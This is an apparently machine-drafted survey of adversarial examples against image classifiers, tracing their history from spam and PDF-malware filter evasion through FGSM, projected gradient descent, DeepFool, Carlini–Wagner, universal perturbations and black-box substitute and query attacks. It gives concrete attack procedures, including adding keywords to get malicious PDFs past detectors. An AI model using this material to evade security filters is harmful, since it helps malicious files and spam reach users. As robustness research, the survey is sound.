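# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and their influence on research into attacks on game-playing and control agents

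## What adversarial examples are and how they were discovered

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known examples are altered photographs. A network that correctly labels a picture of a school bus may label it an ostrich after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in spam filters in the early 2000s, found them in deep image classifiers in the early 2010s, and began looking for them in agents that play games or control robots in 2017. Attackers of agents at first altered what the agent observed, and later played against it.

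The meaning of "adversarial example" has changed. In the early image work, it meant a correctly classified image plus a small perturbation. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term and argues for a wider definition, which requires neither a small change nor an original image. He counts a phone picture he took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a vision model, which tagged it only as "material". His definition also includes attacks that fail, because if success were required, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and couldn't be used to compare models.

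### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that maps pixel values to a label. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one of ten labels. In a neural network, these numbers pass through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most probable one.

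Training sets the weights in those sums. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one image, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. That loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, using many images.

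An attacker can do the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and vary the image. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each of the 784 pixels, how fast the loss rises as the pixel's value increases. If the attacker raises the pixels with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones, the loss rises and the correct label becomes less probable. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that label and changes the pixels to reduce it. A single backward pass gives all 784 entries, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 consists of a single step of this attack.

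### Measuring the change and describing the attacker

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one input value. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and an attacker changes each of 784 pixels by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 2.8. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, both norms are 1. A small L-infinity limit therefore allows faint changes to every pixel but no large change to any of them, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

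The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. It lets researchers test a classifier on images outside the test set. Nobody has labelled those images, so researchers assume that any image within epsilon of a labelled one has the same label. They need a norm for which that assumption is safe. Goodfellow shows that it can fail under L2. He gives an MNIST 4 and an MNIST 9 that are only 2.83 apart, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 readable, has an L2 length of 4.8. He also calls the set-up a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security, where attackers don't have to respect a norm.

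A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake, while a targeted attack must cause a specific one, such as a face-recognition system identifying an intruder as someone with access to the building. The changes an attacker may make depend on the application. Changes to an image are limited in size, as measured by some norm, while changes to a malicious file must leave the malicious code working.

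A white-box attacker knows the network's weights. A grey-box attacker can run the network on any input but lacks the weights, and a black-box attacker sees only final outputs, or nothing at all. Usage varies, however. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reserves "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the input features, and usually the type of learning algorithm, and trains a substitute model on similar data. It classes an attacker who can only send queries as black-box. It adds that no attacker is wholly ignorant, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels and roughly what it classifies. The order of moves also matters. According to Goodfellow, when the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. He attributes the difficulty of the field to the opposite case, where the defender commits first and the attacker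 responds.

Most of this vocabulary also applies to agents, which are programs that take a series of actions, whereas a classifier gives a single answer. A policy is the function an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It is often a neural network, and its input may well be an image of a game screen. The environment returns a reward, a number such as points scored or +1 for a win. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward, without anyone supplying the correct action for each situation. In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent to train against, and in self-play that opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the agent. Because each action affects what the agent observes next, a single mistake may lead to more mistakes, or the agent may recover from it.

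### Evading spam and malware filters

Spammers were fooling learned classifiers before there was any theory of how to do it, by padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights up. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one for each word added to it, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. Adding the most innocent words first kept the number of added words to a minimum. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when the spammer disguised them.

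Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the disguise, and it missed only 93. The test favoured the new filter, though, because the spammer kept optimising against the ordinary one and the new filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy. When the researchers let both sides keep responding to each other, the game never reached a stable state. The filter learned to treat words the spammer used heavily in one round as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and the spammer used them again a round later.

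Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how well an attacker could evade a filter without them. Their attacker sends messages to a test account and sees which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with a message that passes and makes it more like the spam they want to send, repeatedly removing a difference between the two or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still lets the message through. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter, which adds up word weights as naive Bayes does, this procedure changes the spam at most twice as many times as necessary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

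They tested it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with a 23,000-word dictionary needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 34 changes and 25,000 queries. These medians exclude the about 16% of naive Bayes runs in which the attacker never found a starting point. Even 25,000 queries is a lot of test mail, but they had designed the method for ease of proof and expected a spammer with knowledge of the domain to do much better.

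A linear filter is simple to attack because the same words help in every message. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. As late as 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and asking what would happen if someone designed an attack specifically for a nonlinear classifier. Such an attack can use the gradient of the classifier's output to find which features to change at any point, however complicated the function.

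Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, turned that thought into an algorithm, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a sample x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and let x⁰ be the sample that the attacker starts with. The attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

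where d is a distance that suits the application and d_max is the budget. The algorithm takes a small step down the gradient of g, pulls the sample back to the edge of the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats. An optional extra term draws the sample towards regions where legitimate examples are common, since the score can behave erratically in regions where the classifier saw no training data.

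As an illustration, they attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples. They trained it on 100 images to tell a 3 from a 7, then limited the attack to a total change equal to switching about 20 pixels from black to white. The classifier soon mistook an altered 3 for a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. The method did not try to hide the change from human viewers.

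The PDF experiment was closer to a real threat. The detector counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, because it is hard to delete objects from a PDF without breaking it. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Attackers who could not inspect the detector did only slightly worse by training a substitute on 100 samples the detector had labelled and attacking that instead. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder to evade at first, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where gradient descent stalled. Including the extra term allowed the attack to get around these regions.

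### The discovery in deep networks

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to interpret what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label, expecting the background or the object's shape to change. They did not have an attacker in mind when they wrote their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

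Take a classifier f, an image x with m pixels and a wrong label l of one's choice. The perturbation r that they wanted is the solution of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The second condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. The first is awkward, because f jumps from one label to another and so has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the label l:

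minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. They solved this problem with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, and searched for a value of c at which the network classified the altered image as l. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the method only approximates the nearest such image, and a closer one may exist. With a convex loss, it would find the nearest image exactly.

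It worked on every image they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. It classified all the altered photographs they published as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They stressed that they had picked the examples at random.

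On MNIST they needed about ten times as much distortion, around 0.06, which reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger. This made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. The size of the change therefore could not explain the errors, which depended on its direction.

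Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image built to fool one network sometimes fooled another, an effect called transfer. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. The table gives each network's error rate on the altered images.

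| Images altered by | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A (distortion 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A, scaled up to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B, scaled up to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

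At their original size, the perturbations transferred weakly between the halves, causing two or three times the error from random noise. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 made images built against A fool C, which shared no training data with it, 43% of the time. Transfer also varied with the kind of model. In a separate test on the full training set, images built against one small network fooled another of similar design 20.3% of the time and an autoencoder-based classifier 2.7% of the time. Still, any transfer well above the noise level was hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors were accidents of one training run.

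### Why it came as a surprise

Machine learning mostly assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, so test accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on further draws. Many researchers had also taken it as evidence that a network would give a steady answer for images very close to a training image, since the network could recognise new photographs that differed from its training images in thousands of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues stated this smoothness assumption explicitly and found that the networks violated it, even though a tiny change to a picture usually does not change what it shows.

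Statisticians quickly saw that high test accuracy had never guaranteed correct answers on images very close to the test images. A Carnegie Mellon reading group discussed *Intriguing properties* in November 2014, and the speaker's slides survive as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The speaker observed that the networks were not overfitting in any obvious sense, since they did well on held-out images. But even ten million training images leave big gaps around each one, and nothing in the training objective rewards continuity inside the gaps. Martin Azizyan, in the audience, pointed out that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs, with errors arbitrarily close to every image, without affecting its average error. An attacker has no reason to sample from the data distribution and can, as Goodfellow notes, send a single successful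 input repeatedly.

The timing also made the discovery more striking. Goodfellow remarked in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that until recently nearly any input could fool an object recogniser, and people were more surprised when one worked. A failure on an apparently unchanged photograph looked strange only once networks matched people on some benchmarks, around 2013.

### Who found it first

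Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with Szegedy's work. They date adversarial machine learning to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and complain that deep-learning researchers rediscovered what the security community already knew, including substitute models and iterative attacks that project the altered input back within the limit on perturbations. The publication dates support their objection, since Biggio and colleagues presented their attack in Prague in September 2013, before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs on 21 December.

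Goodfellow, a co-author of the later paper, accepts that Biggio's paper came out first but calls the two concurrent, and cites a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio as his earliest written record of Szegedy's result. In an undated interview with Scale AI, Szegedy said he had found the effect in 2011 and left it "lying in my drawer" until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on several odd properties of networks. Other contributors dropped out, and the paper ended up mostly about this effect.

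Biggio and Roli call this a parallel discovery, which seems right. Biggio's group published gradient-based evasion first, including attacks on small neural networks. Their retrospective overstates one point by describing the 2013 digit images as attacks on nonlinear learners, when the original experiment used a linear machine. Szegedy's group was the first to show that deep networks fail on changes people cannot see, and that result drew widespread attention. ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, named the group's paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start the study of attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

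The two groups also formulated the attack differently. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it, while Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that the second method is the proper test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary when the limit allows a more confident error. The first method remains useful for measuring how sensitive a network is to small changes.

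## Computing a perturbation from the network's gradients

The L-BFGS search that Szegedy and colleagues used was too slow for large experiments because it solved a new optimisation problem for every value of its constant c. Over the next four years researchers replaced it with faster or more accurate attacks, all of them white-box.

### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula. Write J(x, y) for the loss on image x with correct label y, and g for its gradient with respect to the n pixel values. For a small perturbation η, the loss is roughly linear:

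J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker wants to make this as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(g).

The perturbation η = ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. Under an L2 limit, the perturbation that raises the linearised loss most is η = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry.

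A linear score shows how much the signs matter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Suppose the score multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and that ε is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The signed perturbation changes every term by 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.00031 in the same direction, so the score moves by 3,072 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has size √n, so the score moves by only about 0.017. The signed perturbation is therefore √3,072 ≈ 55 times as effective, although both have the same L-infinity norm and L2 length. Its effect also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while its L-infinity norm stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail for this reason too.

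For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so the method finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. With the same budget and all ten MNIST digits, the error rate was 99.9% for a softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, and 89.4% for a maxout network, a deeper model whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was higher, at 97.6% compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, and changes of that size are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits.

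The formula above is untargeted. The targeted version subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for the desired label.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a single step of size ε may go well beyond the region where it is accurate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that the fast method caused an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so a larger step gave the attacker almost no advantage. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that accuracy approached zero only at about 128 levels, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

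To fix this, they took steps of one brightness level, computed a new gradient after each, and clipped every pixel to within ε of its original value. They called this the basic iterative method and used 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they also added a version that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

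The choice of target mattered as much as the number of steps. An ordinary Inception v3 network classified 78% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. At ε = 16, one step towards the least likely label reduced its accuracy to 29.5%, and repeated steps towards that label reduced it to 0.7%. Repeated steps without a target reduced it to 25.9%, only slightly lower than the single step did.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterated attack as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and added random starting points. The algorithm runs as follows:

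1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α · sign(g) under an L-infinity limit, or α · g/‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under L-infinity this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value, and under L2 it means shrinking the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Then clip the pixels to their legal range.
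5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Biggio and colleagues had already alternated gradient steps and projections in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that many papers use the names "basic iterative method" and "projected gradient descent" interchangeably. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, which total 0.4 and so are more than enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image.

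The attack uses restarts because the loss has many local maxima, and a single run could get stuck at a poor one. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

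Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. The table shows how an MNIST network they trained to resist attacks performed as they used more computation to attack it.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

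Increasing the number of gradients from 40 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by only 3.9 percentage points, but accuracy was still falling. The 89.3% figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might produce a lower figure.

Later work has mostly changed how the attack takes each step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε, adjusts the step size as it goes and adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction. The Frank-Wolfe method needs no projection. Under an L-infinity limit, it moves part of the way towards the point that the fast gradient sign method would choose, so it never leaves the budget. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the plain Frank-Wolfe method reduced accuracy more than projected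 gradient descent on all three types of model and both datasets.

### The shortest way across the boundary

An attack with a fixed budget shows whether a network fails within ε, but not how close the nearest failure is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had worked on that second problem before the iterated attacks appeared. They started from a linear classifier with two labels, which decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest route from an image x to the boundary, where f is zero, runs at right angles to it:

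r = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖₂ is 0.55, so an image with a score of 0.5 is 0.90 from the boundary. The attacker can reach the boundary by changing each pixel by 0.016, about four brightness levels.

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation equals zero, and repeats until the label changes. This usually took fewer than three rounds. DeepFool then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary of each wrong label and moves toward the nearest, which requires a separate gradient for every label it considers.

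On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for the L-BFGS search and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, L-BFGS more than 50 and the fast method 0.18. The comparison put the fast method at a disadvantage, because it is designed for the L-infinity norm and had to use one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Measured in L-infinity, DeepFool's advantage over it on the same network fell from a factor of five to a factor of three.

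DeepFool is greedy, so it may miss a closer point on the boundary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool cannot target a chosen label.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They wanted an attack strong enough to test a defence called defensive distillation, and their main improvement was to the loss function.

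Most attacks raise the usual training loss, cross-entropy. But a network misclassifies an image only when a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one, and a high loss does not guarantee that. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30% and the best wrong label 20%, so the network is still right, with a loss of 1.20. In the second, the correct label has 35% and a wrong one 57%, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 1.06. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the first version.

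Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and settled on one that measures the gap between labels directly. Let Zᵢ(x′) be the network's score for label i before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a target label t, the margin loss is

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

With κ = 0, the loss falls to zero as soon as t draws level with the highest of the other scores. A larger κ demands a bigger lead and so a more confident mistake. The attack then solves

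minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The second formula is a change of variables. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w, and the attacker can optimise w without clipping. Clipping gave perturbations of nearly the same size in their tests, but it interferes with optimisers that use momentum. The change of variables let them use Adam, which was much faster than plain gradient descent.

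The constant c balances distance against success. If it is too small, the image barely changes, and if it is too large, the attack moves straight toward the target label with little regard for distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked, trying 20 values with 10,000 steps each. The choice of loss affects how well any single c can work. With cross-entropy, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about ½ near the adversarial one, so any c large enough to start changing the image was far too large by the end. On MNIST with random targets, cross-entropy and the margin loss both always succeeded, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss.

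The L-infinity norm needed another adjustment, because it depends only on the most-changed pixel. Gradient descent would shrink that pixel's change while another grew, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes were below it.

The attack found a perturbation for every image and target tested. In L2, untargeted perturbations for ImageNet photographs averaged 0.32, against DeepFool's 0.91. Targeted perturbations averaged 0.96 for a random label and 2.22 for the least likely label. Under L-infinity, the improvement over earlier work was smaller. With random ImageNet targets, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 2% of the time. Its iterated version succeeded 99% of the time, with an average change of 0.01, compared with 0.006 for the new attack. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each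 image, the iterated version found slightly smaller changes than the new attack.

Evidence on the margin loss is also mixed when the loss is tested separately from the rest of the attack. Mądry and colleagues used it in projected gradient descent against their own CIFAR-10 network and found it slightly weaker than cross-entropy. The network's accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

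### Budgets, distances and costs

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two kinds. Fixed-budget attacks, such as Biggio's, work within a limit on the size of the change, while minimum-norm attacks, such as Szegedy's, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Researchers usually report the success rate of a fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent, and the mean or median size of the changes found by a minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's. The sizes for individual images are more informative because they give the success rate at any budget ε, which is the share of images fooled by a change of size ε or less. A fixed-budget attack can provide the same information if the attacker repeats it with different budgets to find the smallest that works for each image.

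The costs differ enormously. These are approximate numbers of gradient computations for one image.

| Attack | Looks for | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Highest loss within ε | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | Highest loss within ε | Steps × restarts: 40 to 2,000 on MNIST |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | Up to about 30 with ten labels |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Smallest change to a chosen label | 200,000 at the settings above |

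The last figure is higher than usually necessary. Adam came within 5% of the best result after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and Carlini and Wagner reported that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is practical for attacking a few pictures, but too slow for generating new attacks at every step of training.

Published comparisons often gave one attack far more computation than another. Cinà and colleagues instead tested 102 implementations, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A score of 100% meant matching the smallest perturbation any of them found for each image. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored about 97.5%, the fast gradient sign method 62.9% and the lowest-ranked version of DeepFool 46.8%. DeepFool had done better than the fast method in the 2015 comparison. The order probably reversed in part because the fast method could now use a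 different ε for each image. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

Details of the code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. One library's version of Auto-PGD scored 26% in a test where the original scored 90.9%, because its five default restarts used up its allowance. On ImageNet under L-infinity, a version with a rescaled margin loss scored 97%, while the original, with cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two programs also searched for the smallest budget in different ways.

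### One pattern for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can instead compute one perturbation in advance and add it to almost any image. The method looks for a vector v, with norm at most ξ, that changes the network's label for at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images when added to them.

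Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x, if x + v still gets the same label as x, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across the boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back so that its norm is at most ξ. It repeats these passes until v fools the network on enough of the images.

With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 brightness levels, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. These rates include pictures that the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite error rates. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still changed more than 30% of labels on the GoogLeNet network. According to *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial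 Perturbations* (2019), a later method needed only 64 training images.

A network has many such patterns. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, they got patterns that looked alike but were nearly at right angles to one another. The network gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, though the algorithm did not target those labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

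A pattern takes a lot of computation to find, since each pass may run DeepFool on every training image. Applying it afterwards takes one addition per picture and no gradients, and the attacker can use it against networks other than the one it was computed for. The pattern computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks, while the one for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%.

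## Attacks without the network's weights and attacks on physical objects

White-box attacks require the network's weights, which companies rarely publish. They also require control over every pixel, which an attacker doesn't have when the image comes from a camera. From 2016 on, researchers found ways to remove each requirement.

### Training a substitute

Szegedy and colleagues found that images built to fool one network sometimes fool another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this transfer to attack a classifier when they could see only the labels it returned. As in Biggio's PDF experiment, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, builds inputs that fool the substitute, and uses them against the target.

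The attacker has to choose which images to have labelled. Random noise did not work, because a substitute trained on it failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues instead used this procedure:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Have the target label them, and train the substitute on the results.
3. For each image x, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, and create a new image x + λ · sign(gradient), with λ = 0.1.
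4. Add the new images to the set and go back to step 2.

The new images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, and extra labels there help most in locating the target's decision boundary. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

The researchers tested the attack on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing how it worked. They uploaded MNIST digits to each service, so they were attacking classifiers made for the experiment, not the companies' own products. MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate. A substitute whose training started from 150 MNIST test images was only 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images built using it. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop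 trackpad, the substitute was 67.0% accurate and the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. The attack can therefore work with an inaccurate substitute, as long as the substitute's decision boundary resembles the target's. These tests used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, which visibly changes the images.

The researchers also tried logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, as the substitute against Amazon and Google. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

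| Labels requested | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements were to reverse the sign of the step λ periodically and to extend only a random sample of the images in later rounds. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute did so well with 800 labels.

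The target does not need to have gradients. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes substitutes for networks, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Decision trees were the hardest to copy. In one test by Papernot and colleagues, a network substitute gave the same label as its target on 61% of digits when the target was a decision tree and 89% when it was another network.

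### Querying the target directly

An attacker can also optimise the image directly against the target, without using a substitute. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence in each label, from hard-label attacks, which use only its top label.

With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to change one pixel slightly, query again and see how much the score moves. This takes 785 queries for one gradient of an MNIST digit, and 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A cheaper way is to move all the pixels at once in a random direction u:

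gradient ≈ average over u of [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ · u,

where f is the score, σ is a small step and the entries of u are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Fifty directions cost 100 queries. The estimate is noisy, but the attacker can use it in projected gradient descent in place of the true gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a query attack on Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made recogniser that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data.

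When an attacker can see only the predicted label, a small change to the image usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker works from the decision boundary. The attacker first finds any misclassified image, however different from the original, and searches the line between the two for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then moves along the boundary towards the original.

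One group of methods treats the second stage as a search over directions. Let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction θ. The attacker wants the θ with the smallest g. To test a slightly different direction, they query the network once at the current distance along it. A wrong label there usually means the boundary is closer in the new direction. Combining many such answers gives an approximate gradient of g.

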